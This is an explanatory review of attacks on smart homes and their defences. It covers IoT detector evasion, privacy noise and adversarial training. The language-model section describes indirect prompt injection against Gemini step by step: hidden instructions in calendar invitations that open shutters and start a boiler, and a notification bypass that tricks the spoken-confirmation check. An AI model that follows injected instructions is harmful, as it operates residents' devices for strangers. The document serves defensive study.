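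Timing also mattered on some devices. When the attacker's one-minute periods were offset from the detector's by 30 seconds, the success rate against a Belkin motion sensor fell to 23%, while the Chromecast results hardly changed.

Adding upper limits to the trees, based on the most traffic each device produced in training, let them detect 92% of the disguised attacks. Smaller floods still got through, averaging 117 packets a minute for the kind used in the live test. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) examines the harder case where the attacker can't inspect the detector.

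### What the attacker must have first

Most of these studies assume a conventional break-in, or some other way of altering the data, before the adversarial step begins.

| Study | What the attacker already has | What the adversarial step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Control of messages from the sensors, and full knowledge of the controller and detector | False occupants who don't set off the anomaly detector |
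| Singh and Sikdar | A way to change meter data, such as a hacked meter or router | Wrong appliance labels from a model the attacker can't inspect |
| Newaz and colleagues | A way to change readings from medical devices | A wrong condition or activity |
| Anthi and colleagues | The password for the home's wireless router | A flood that the detector labels as normal |
| Pashamokhtari and colleagues | An infected phone or computer on the home network, and full knowledge of the detector | A flood that looks like a device's ordinary traffic |

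An attacker can disconnect a camera or falsely report that a room is freezing without adversarial examples, but the household would soon notice. Evasion is worth the effort if the attacker wants to stay undetected for weeks, as in SHATTER, or keep using the devices. The attacker generally has to break in first. The main exception is the voice commands that SHATTER assumes can switch on appliances, but the researchers relied on earlier work for these and didn't play any in a real home.

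The same combination appears in malware. Zargarzadeh and Islam (2026), in *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection*, added harmless calculations to the Mirai malware to disguise its effect on a device's power use. On smartphones already running the malware, this got past trained detectors 75.2% of the time on average.

### Residents who fool their own smart home

Residents can also use adversarial examples to protect their privacy. Many homes send their sensor readings to an outside company's platform, which runs the automation rules. The company could also feed the readings to a classifier and learn when people cook, sleep or go out. Aghvamipanah and colleagues designed a system called PTAP to prevent this, and the false cooktop voltage came from their example of how it works.

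PTAP runs on a trusted device in the home. It passes on every real reading unchanged and adds false ones chosen to mislead an activity classifier. Because false readings can trigger rules, PTAP keeps its own copy of each rule, works out which commands the false readings will cause, and blocks those commands when they come back from the platform. In the example, it blocks the command to switch off the cooktop.

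The researchers tested PTAP on about 180 hours of recordings from one person in an apartment full of sensors. Their classifier recognised the person's activities with about 91% accuracy. One fixed pattern of false readings, computed in advance, reduced this to 6.7%. The same pattern also reduced the accuracy of three other classifiers from 78–94% to 4–9%.

These figures probably overstate the privacy gained. The person was working at a computer in the office for about 67% of the labelled minutes, so a company could ignore the sensors, always guess "office computing", and be right about two-thirds of the time. It would miss every other activity, including cooking and sleeping, which the resident may most want to hide. A company that managed to get correct labels could also retrain its classifier on the noisy data, which the researchers accept would make PTAP much less effective.

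In a simulated day with five automation rules, 5,096 false readings caused 42 unwanted commands, and PTAP blocked them all. That test used a milder kind of noise than the one behind the 6.7% result, with about 9 false readings a minute instead of roughly 160. PTAP also can't block actions outside the home, such as an email warning about high power use, so it doesn't disguise the readings that trigger those rules.

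## What changes when a language model controls the home?

In an ordinary smart home, a classifier produces a label and a fixed rule determines the response. A language model can do both jobs. It reads the resident's request, looks up any information it needs, and chooses which device to operate. An attacker may then be able to influence the home by putting a few sentences of plain English in a calendar invitation. In 2025 researchers used this method on Google's Gemini assistant to raise the shutters and start the boiler in a Tel Aviv apartment, and one of them got past Google's fixes later that year.

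### Requests, outside content and permissions

Suppose a resident asks, "Do I have time to warm up the bathroom before my first meeting?" The assistant needs to read the calendar, which other people can write to, and it needs permission to use the heater. The language model receives the developer's instructions, the request and the calendar entries as one text and generates a continuation. The continuation may contain an answer for the resident, and it may also contain a command to a tool, which ordinary software carries out with the resident's permissions.

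*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini divides up this work. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the task and calls on specialised agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. Each agent keeps its working text private and returns only its output to the orchestrator. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent can't call the home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output may include an event title written by the sender of the invitation.

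### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types malicious commands into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in outside material, such as an email, document or calendar invitation, that the assistant later reads for another user. The indirect form matters more in homes because the attacker doesn't need to use the victim's assistant.

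In an evasion attack, something like a patterned jacket makes a detector wrong about what is in the picture. Prompt injection also works through the model's input, but a language model can read an invitation correctly and still follow instructions from the wrong person, so better perception alone wouldn't fix the problem.

An attacker may also need less knowledge and equipment. Nassi and colleagues contrast their attacks with a decade of research on attacking image classifiers, which often assumed full knowledge of the model, expensive hardware and rare expertise. They wrote their own prompts in readable English, without computing gradients. Attackers can still use gradients for prompt injection, as in the audio clips optimised against voice models. They can also send one invitation to many people with almost no extra effort.

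A successful injection can also do more than the jacket, which can only stop an alert, because it can potentially make the assistant use any of its tools.

### The calendar invitation experiments

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts. The attacks on home devices worked like this:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
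2. The resident asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent fetches the titles, and its output puts the instructions into the orchestrator's text.
3. Gemini lists the events. The instructions tell it to do nothing more until the resident gives an ordinary reply, such as "thanks".
4. The resident thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator calls the home agent, which operates the device.

The delay bypasses the rule against one agent starting another because the orchestrator makes the second call itself, in response to a new message from the user. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, demonstrated this trick against Gemini in February 2024, according to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

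The paper refers to opening the apartment's windows, but WIRED describes smart shutters rolling up on four of them. Raised shutters would let somebody look in, but a burglar would also need an open or broken window.

It is less clear how many households a stranger could have reached. Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings. The researchers replied that some of their attacks used email subjects or document titles instead of invitations. But the paper's email demonstrations involve a Zoom call and stolen email subjects, and every attack it describes on home devices uses a calendar invitation. The known-senders setting might not stop a former partner or colleague whom the calendar already recognises.

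### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the study's 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a car security standard. Each scenario's impact is its highest score in any of four areas: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A table then converts impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

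The shutter attack gets 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which is just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". The impact is "critical" because someone could photograph the residents through the window. The possibility of a burglary counts only as "severe".

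| Original risk | Scenarios | Risk after assumed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive speech, starting the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

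Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but ten of the 14 they list have that rating, which is 71%. They didn't demonstrate three of the 14 themselves. They argue that phishing would work like their spam attack and that a worm could build on their email theft, and they rely on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation. Without those three, eight of the remaining 11 are high to critical, which rounds to 73%, though the paper doesn't explain the figure this way.

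The same ten scenarios would still be rated high or above if the attack were slightly harder than the researchers thought. Taking one point off any of the six scores would lower the likelihood to "likely" without changing that result. But none of the six scores measures how often an attack succeeds, so "very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt. The scale also counts switching on a light as a high risk, because even a negligible effect on the user's surroundings gets a "moderate" safety score.

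### Google's fixes and the reassessed risk

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. By late June it had added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google said it had rerun the original prompts and many variations to check the fixes. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

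Nassi and colleagues also reassessed the risk, but they did this on paper, without attacking Gemini again. They assumed a combination of five defences:

- Agents keep their working text separate from each other.
- One agent can't start another, and the user has to confirm any second tool in the same step.
- Simple fixed checks look for abnormal inputs and outputs, such as attempts to call an agent.
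- The user has to confirm actions that involve outside data.
- The system compares what it would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ.

They judged that getting past all five defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. The new scores average 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", so no scenario rates above medium. Raising any one score by a point would bring the average to 1.33 and the likelihood to "moderately likely", and the six scenarios that had dropped to medium would be high again.

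### A way past the fixes, through notifications

One of the three researchers, Or Yair, soon tested Google's new defences. His original account, *Gemini's Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026), describes attacks sent as messages through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS and similar apps. The victim asks Gemini's voice assistant to read out new notifications, and one of them contains instructions for Gemini.

The delayed trick now failed every time. By trial and error, Yair found that Gemini would still open a window if it had just asked the user about it and the user had said yes. He inferred that a security check was comparing Gemini's last message with the user's reply. The attack therefore made Gemini ask two questions at once. One was about the window, and was in a language the victim didn't speak or in the text of a link, which the voice assistant displayed but didn't read aloud. The other was harmless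 and in English. When the victim said "yes" to the English question, the check apparently treated it as permission to open the window.

The same method could save false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which the 2025 attacks had failed to do. It could also schedule a task that read the victim's recent messages every evening.

Yair reported the attacks on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved content classifier had stopped them, and SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. SafeBreach lists no CVE number for the flaw (The Hacker News, 2026).

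The assumption in the earlier paper's reassessment that attackers would need months of specialist work now looks too optimistic. Yair describes text messages and patient experimenting, and doesn't mention a cluster of graphics processors. The bypass doesn't directly disprove the reassessment, because Google's defences weren't identical to the five in the paper. The bypass also exposes a weakness in spoken confirmation, since the attacker can influence the confirmation question as well as the action.

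### Tests of other home assistants

Much less is known about other companies' products. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* reports no widely known, unpatched exploit that would let an attacker remotely take over current Alexa devices in 2026, but that is little evidence of how Alexa handles hostile text. Attackers can also inject instructions through sound. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), an instruction spoken alongside a request about the air conditioning made a smart-home agent turn off the burglar alarm.

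Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, looked at the related problem of whether a model can tell a resident's command from speech on television, text on a screen or a conversation between people. They filmed 17 short scenes in a home and gave them to models that can process images or sound. Only three scenes called for action. A vision model never acted wrongly in the other 14, but it also failed to act in any of the three. Adding automatic transcripts of the speech made it act wrongly in four scenes and didn't help with the three that called for action. One arrangement, in which a third model weighed the decisions of two others, acted correctly in one of the three.

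Every configuration failed to raise the alarm for a real fall, although some asked the user what to do, which counted as not acting. A program that always refused would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%, so even a useless assistant could get a high accuracy score. The study is a small pilot with research models, and only three scenes involved commands from a screen or loudspeaker. Still, it suggests that making a model more suspicious of its surroundings can put residents at risk.

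### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar-sounding problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a doorbell app lets the owner search for a visitor by name and pastes the typed text directly into an SQL command. An attacker can type a name, then punctuation that marks the end of the name, then a new command, perhaps one that deletes every record.

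The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the app sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever the attacker types as a visitor's name to look up, not as part of the command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, 8 December 2025) that developers cannot enforce a separation between commands and data in a language model as they can in a database. A database processes the two differently. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, whether the earlier tokens came from the developer, the resident or a stranger's invitation. Developers can train the model to give outside text less authority, or label that text as data, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret.

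David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who has fewer. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but for language models David C recommends making attacks less likely and less damaging, and not using a model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

This argument is based on how the models work now, and it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. The notification attack fits the argument well, since Google blocked one phrasing and Yair found another. Google also says indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

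### Limits on permissions outside the model

Even if the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, ordinary software around it can limit what it does. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes information from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an invitation has no right to operate the shutters, so an assistant that has just read the invitation can't operate them either. The software that enforces this doesn't need to recognise the attack, so rewording the invitation's title wouldn't help the attacker.

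The rule would probably have stopped the shutter and boiler attacks, provided it still applied when the resident said "thanks" and the stranger's text was still in the conversation. It would also block some useful requests. A resident might say, "If my sister's message says she's on her way, turn on the heating." The sister has no account in the house, so a strict version of the rule would block this. The resident could approve the action separately, but an assistant that asks for approval too often is much less convenient.

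Fixed limits on particular devices are simpler. According to Google's help page, the Gemini mobile app can't unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN, and it sends the user to the Google Home app for unsupported actions. Even an injection that completely controlled the model couldn't open the front door, because the model has no tool for it. The app can operate shutters and heaters, however, and Google warns users not to rely on it where a device that fails to start or stop could hurt someone. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) recommends "closed-world actuation" for the gateways that control connected devices, which in a home could mean a fixed list of permitted actions. For example, the list could allow heating only between 16 and 23 °C, which would prevent an instruction hidden in an email from setting it to 35 °C.

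Such limits can make an assistant less capable. Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for automating homes, has an interface that lets a language model use only devices exposed to it, through predefined kinds of request. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, rejected this interface because it was too narrow and excluded all administrative tasks. They gave their agents a broader one so that the agents could repair failed automations and respond to power cuts. Their experiments measured how well the agents did these jobs but didn't include prompt injection.

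Confirmation is safer if it also happens outside the model. Ordinary software could show a button that names the device and the action, in the resident's own language, and accept nothing else as approval. A spoken "yes" to another question would then have no effect. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action and a way to reverse it. These measures would help if an attack opened the shutters, but much less if it stole an email.

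Limiting which devices an assistant can control does not stop it from giving false information. In Yair's tests, Gemini read out invented messages and attributed them to people the victim knew. A resident who hears that a relative is waiting outside may well unlock the door, even if the assistant has no permission to unlock it.

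## Which defences work, and what do they cost on household devices?

Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked examples, has resisted attacks best in tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes a great deal of computing. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter its label, but those changes are tiny compared with the ones a patterned jacket makes to a camera image. Many other defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. A household may therefore gain more from measures outside the classifier, such as a second sensor, a PIN or a limit on how long the boiler can run.

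### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after an attacker has made each example as misleading as the perturbation budget allows. Developers look for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where x is a training input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's task, and the minimisation outside is the developer's. A training program alternates between them:

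1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, using the model's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, still with the correct labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that loss, and start again with a new batch.

The program has to compute new attacks each time, because every adjustment changes the model and old perturbations may no longer fool it.

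The movement detector with 400 inputs shows what this does to a model. An attacker who changes each reading by 0.05 can raise its loss from 0.20 to 0.97. Suppose a narrower detector uses only the 20 squares where a walking person causes the most change, with a weight of 0.5 each, and gives the same person a score of 1.2. Its loss without an attack is 0.26, so ordinary training would favour the original detector. But the attacker can lower the narrow detector's score by only 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, to 0.7, which raises its loss to 0.40. Because this is less than 0.97, adversarial training would favour the narrow detector, and the household would get slightly worse results on ordinary days.

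The public leaderboard RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary models. In the table below, the two accuracy columns describe the most robust model on each test. The last column averages over all models that Bunzel matched with an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

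| Pictures | Perturbation budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

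For comparison, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD with the same budget of 8/255. Progress since then has been slow, and when Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. All four leading models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which damped small variations in the internal signals of networks that others had already trained against attacks. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

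### What robust training costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the earlier record of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked each training picture with ten PGD steps, which makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on 500 million mostly synthetic samples. It classifies pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

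More computing alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from many smaller training runs that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. In 727 of them, the labellers mostly couldn't recognise the original object after the attack, and some of these pictures seemed to show a different one. Without those 727, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three people from one laboratory are a very small sample, but their results suggest that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can sometimes make the object in such small pictures unrecognisable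 to people too.

A manufacturer pays to train a model once, but every device has to store and run it. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller network of 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59%. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 79 megabytes, which is a lot for a cheap camera. They estimate that a developer can halve a network's size without losing robustness by using about 10% more computing for training, but only if the network starts at the most efficient size.

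Much smaller models seem to lose more accuracy under attack. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) trained a large and a compact network to recognise how a radio signal encodes its data. The large network had 801,675 parameters and the compact one 230,699, or about 3.2 and 0.9 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. After adversarial training, the large network was right 86.3% of the time under the weakest PGD attack they list and 63.1% under the strongest. Under the same two attacks, the compact network was right 78.8% and 50.79% of the time.

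To narrow this difference, the researchers trained the compact network to copy how the large one distributes its attention across an attacked signal. This worked better than five existing training methods against attackers with full knowledge of the model. The attacks were standard ones, but they already target the whole model because the defence adds nothing to it after training. The study's scenario is military eavesdropping, so its results are better evidence of how hard it is to shrink a robust model than of how the defence would work on household sensors.

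Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A camera model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still be fooled by a small, bright patch. A developer could add patches to the training data, but would have to guess their size, position and style, and a burglar could try something else.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof that no attack will succeed if its changes to a picture stay below a certain size. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A slight change to the original picture can't change the label counts much, because the noise makes the altered copies statistically similar to the unaltered ones.

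Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this idea into an exact formula in 2019. If σ is the strength of the noise on each input value, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up, the label can't change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is called the certified radius, and it limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

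R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The formula is exact for the movement detector. Noise of 0.5 on each of the 400 readings makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1.0. The usual score is 1.5, so the detector still reports movement on 93.3% of the noisy copies. This gives a certified radius of 0.75, which equals the smallest change that flips the label. For a neural network, the guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original network, and the true distance to an error may be greater than R.

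A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Spread evenly over a small CIFAR-10 picture, it allows each value to change by about three brightness steps out of 255. Spread evenly over the 6.2 million values in a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, it allows about 0.07 of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. That already exceeds the radius, and a printed patch exceeds it by much more. The guarantee also doesn't cover large physical changes, such as a different camera angle or a porch lamp that brightens the whole scene.

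A certified label can still be wrong. If the software labels an intruder as a cat, certification guarantees only that small changes to the input won't alter that label.

The main drawback on a household device is delay. The software estimates the probabilities by sampling, so it must allow for sampling error. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would be about 1.23. A camera that needs 20 milliseconds per picture would take two seconds for 100 copies and 20 seconds for 1,000, by which time a visitor may have left. Noise of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so the developer has to train the model on very noisy pictures, which usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

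### Why many filters and detectors failed

A filter that cleans up the input before classification seems to need much less computation. Suppose a manufacturer rounds every reading in the movement detector to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a reading then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to choose which way to change the input. A tester who tried only PGD would report that the filter stops every attack.

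An attacker who knows about the filter can compute the gradient as if it weren't there, then move every reading by 0.05 as before. If the readings are spread evenly between the rounding steps, about half of them cross to the next step and change by 0.1, while the others stay the same. The attack lowers the score by 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.0, the same as without the filter.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this trick and similar ones on nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by making gradients useless, whether or not their designers intended this. They defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. Four of the seven, used on their own, had 0% accuracy under the new attacks. Against defences that transformed the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations,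 as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle had done for camera angles. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that didn't hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has overestimated a defence: an attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, an attacker who can't see inside the model (black-box) does better than one who can (white-box), or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that automates some of these checks, including the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks.

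After 2018, designers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Often the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

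Some of the thirteen defences were designed to detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. An attacker can often get past such a detector by choosing an ordinary picture from another category and altering the input until the network's internal signals match those for that picture, so the detector finds nothing unusual. Combining methods didn't reliably help either. Several defences included adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attacks used in training were too weak.

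Tests of defences have become even harder to interpret when they involve language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a decade of work hasn't solved even the simple problem of defending against small changes to pictures, where researchers can set a limit on the changes and count the errors. A hostile calendar invitation has no such limit, since the attacker can write anything. The strongest attacks on language models often come from people experimenting by hand, so a developer can't run a standard search for the worst case. Companies also update their assistants without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

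Some of these problems are milder in a home. A researcher may need a second language model to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, but anyone can see whether the shutters went up. Rando and colleagues accept that success is often easy to measure when an injected instruction aims at a specific action. They also discuss the view that several imperfect layers of protection may be enough in practice, and agree that such layers have helped users. But they worry that a lower average success rate doesn't show what a determined attacker could do. For example, after Google blocked the invitation attacks on Gemini, one of the researchers behind them got in through notifications.

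### Checking an event against other sensors

A house can also check a reported event against the physical side effects it should have. When a door closes, the light changes, the air pressure shifts and nearby objects shake slightly. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Peeves, a system that learns these effects and uses them to decide whether a reported event happened. It is meant for cases such as a hacked door sensor falsely reporting an arrival, which causes the house to switch to "home mode" and unlock the back door.

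Researchers installed 48 sensors in an office and recorded 2,773 events of 22 types over two weeks, while four people worked there as usual. For each type of event, a small linear classifier compared the readings around the reported time with those from just before. The classifier separated real events from false reports perfectly for nine of the 22 types. For 15 types, it could detect more than 99.9% of false reports made at random times without rejecting any real event.

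Birnbach and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how the system works, reads all the sensors live and waits for a good moment. If someone has just walked past the fridge, for example, a false report that its door closed may look more believable. The results varied widely:

| Event | Real events tested | Real events rejected, with 99.9% of random false reports detected | Success of the patient attacker, with 99% of random false reports detected |
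|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 0 | 2% |
| Fridge closed | 29 | 0 | 56% |
| Window opened | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Window closed | 24 | 8 | 31% |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 15 | 9% |
| Radiator switched off | 21 | 21 | 0% |

The fridge's 56% comes from the looser setting in the last column, which Birnbach and colleagues used for every event to make the comparison fair. With the strictest setting, the system could have caught every false fridge report without rejecting a real one. By contrast, switching off the radiator has so little immediate effect on the room that the system could reach 99.9% detection only by rejecting every real event.

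The vibration from a closing door was most distinctive over the four seconds after the event, so a rule that checks for this evidence can't act immediately. A four-second delay hardly matters for heating, but it would be annoying for a hall light.

The study assumes that the patient attacker can read the checking sensors but can't alter them, and that the central hub is secure. An attacker who could also change those sensors' readings would face a linear classifier, the easiest kind to fool by calculation. Peeves doesn't cover attacks that hide a real event, so it wouldn't help if a jacket stopped a camera from reporting a visitor. The study tested it in one office, where the sensors stayed in the same places, so a household that moves its furniture might have to retrain the system.

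Fu (2022), in *Effective Security Schemes for Smart Home Internet of Things*, describes a related system that learns how devices normally affect each other. It derives likely connections from the home's automation rules and device types, then keeps only those it can confirm in the event logs. Its accuracy was above 97% in four real test homes and similar settings. Such checks rely on messages arriving on time, but Fu also found a weakness in the way many household devices handle late messages. Fu tested it on 50 devices and showed that an attacker could quietly hold back an event or a command.

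### Finding the sensor that lies

Cross-checking can also help when an attacker controls part of a system and uses it to fool a classifier. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) examines an activity monitor with devices on the chest, wrist and ankle, much like the one Kurniawan and colleagues attacked. Its model is trained to work with some inputs missing, so it can classify the activity once with all three devices, then again without each one in turn. If the model classifies the activity as walking with high confidence only when the ankle device is included, the attacker may be controlling that device.

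The method missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of normal data. It identified 92% of the compromised sensors, but only 72% of the sensors it flagged were compromised. Each decision used 500 readings, or about ten seconds of data. At one decision every ten seconds, a monitor would make 8,640 a day, and a 6% false alarm rate would produce more than 500 false alarms. It would have to wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone, which would delay a real warning.

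The attacker in these tests knew the activity model and tried to change its main answer, but not to keep the answers calculated with one device left out consistent. The researchers argue that an attacker can't avoid this inconsistency, since a hacked ankle device has no influence on a calculation that leaves it out. The inconsistency is therefore a stronger basis for a detector than an unusual texture in a picture. But if the chest and wrist readings fit both walking and climbing stairs, an attacker might switch between those two labels without causing much disagreement.

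### Asking a second speech recogniser

Adversarial audio often fools one speech recogniser but not another. Fu's detector therefore sends each recording to several recognisers at once and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree. It classified more than 98% of recordings correctly in a set of 1,125 normal and 1,125 adversarial recordings.

In real homes, normal speech is far more common than attacks. If the detector wrongly rejected 2% of normal commands, a family that gives 50 commands a day would have to repeat about one a day, and almost every alarm would be false. The recognisers can work in parallel, so the delay depends mostly on the slowest one, but the device or the company's servers have to run all of them.

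Fu also tested the detector on attack methods absent from its training data. That is a useful test, but an adaptive attacker would search for a sound that all the recognisers mishear the same way. The detector relies on attacks not transferring between models, and this assumption looks weaker now that audio clips made for open models have worked on commercial voice agents. The detector also can't stop the ultrasound and laser attacks, because every good recogniser should transcribe those commands the same way.

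### PINs, confirmations, limits and safe defaults

Simple rules that limit what a smart home system can do don't depend on recognising an attack. They work best for rare actions that could cause serious harm, where an extra step is only a small inconvenience to residents.

| Safeguard | Harm it can prevent | What it leaves open | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN with three guesses | A forged voice or face opening the door | Somebody who has overheard or seen the PIN | Residents and guests must remember it, and a prankster can lock them out |
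| Confirmation on a phone | A false command unlocking a door or switching off an alarm | A resident who taps "yes" out of habit | An extra step each time, and trouble if the phone is dead |
| Limits on temperature, power or running time | Large bills, overheating and damage from false readings | Smaller losses within the limits | Residents must override them on unusual days |
| Safe default when sensors disagree | A dangerous action based on one false reading | Attacks that fool all the sensors together | More manual work and more alerts |

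An intruder who is allowed three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Someone whose patterned glasses make the camera recognise them as a resident would still have to enter the PIN.

Confirmation requests lose their value if they come too often. A household that unlocks its front door six times a day would get almost 2,200 requests a year, and residents would soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to ask only about unusual commands, such as an unlock at 3 am or one that arrives while every resident's phone is away from home.

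Limits on what a device can do reduce the damage even if nobody notices the attack. If false readings keep a 2-kilowatt heater on all day, it uses 48 kilowatt-hours. A limit of four hours a day reduces that to 8, whether the cause is an adversarial example, a hacked thermostat or a stuck valve. On a very cold day, the residents would have to extend the limit themselves.

The right default depends on the device. A cooktop should switch off if its readings make no sense, but a freezer should stay on. A front door should stay locked from the outside, but people inside must always be able to open it by hand in case of fire. Heating should keep running at a low level so that the pipes don't freeze. A fall monitor with conflicting readings could ask the resident whether they are all right and call a relative if there is no answer. Some of those calls would be false alarms, but they would do much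 less harm than leaving an injured person on the floor.

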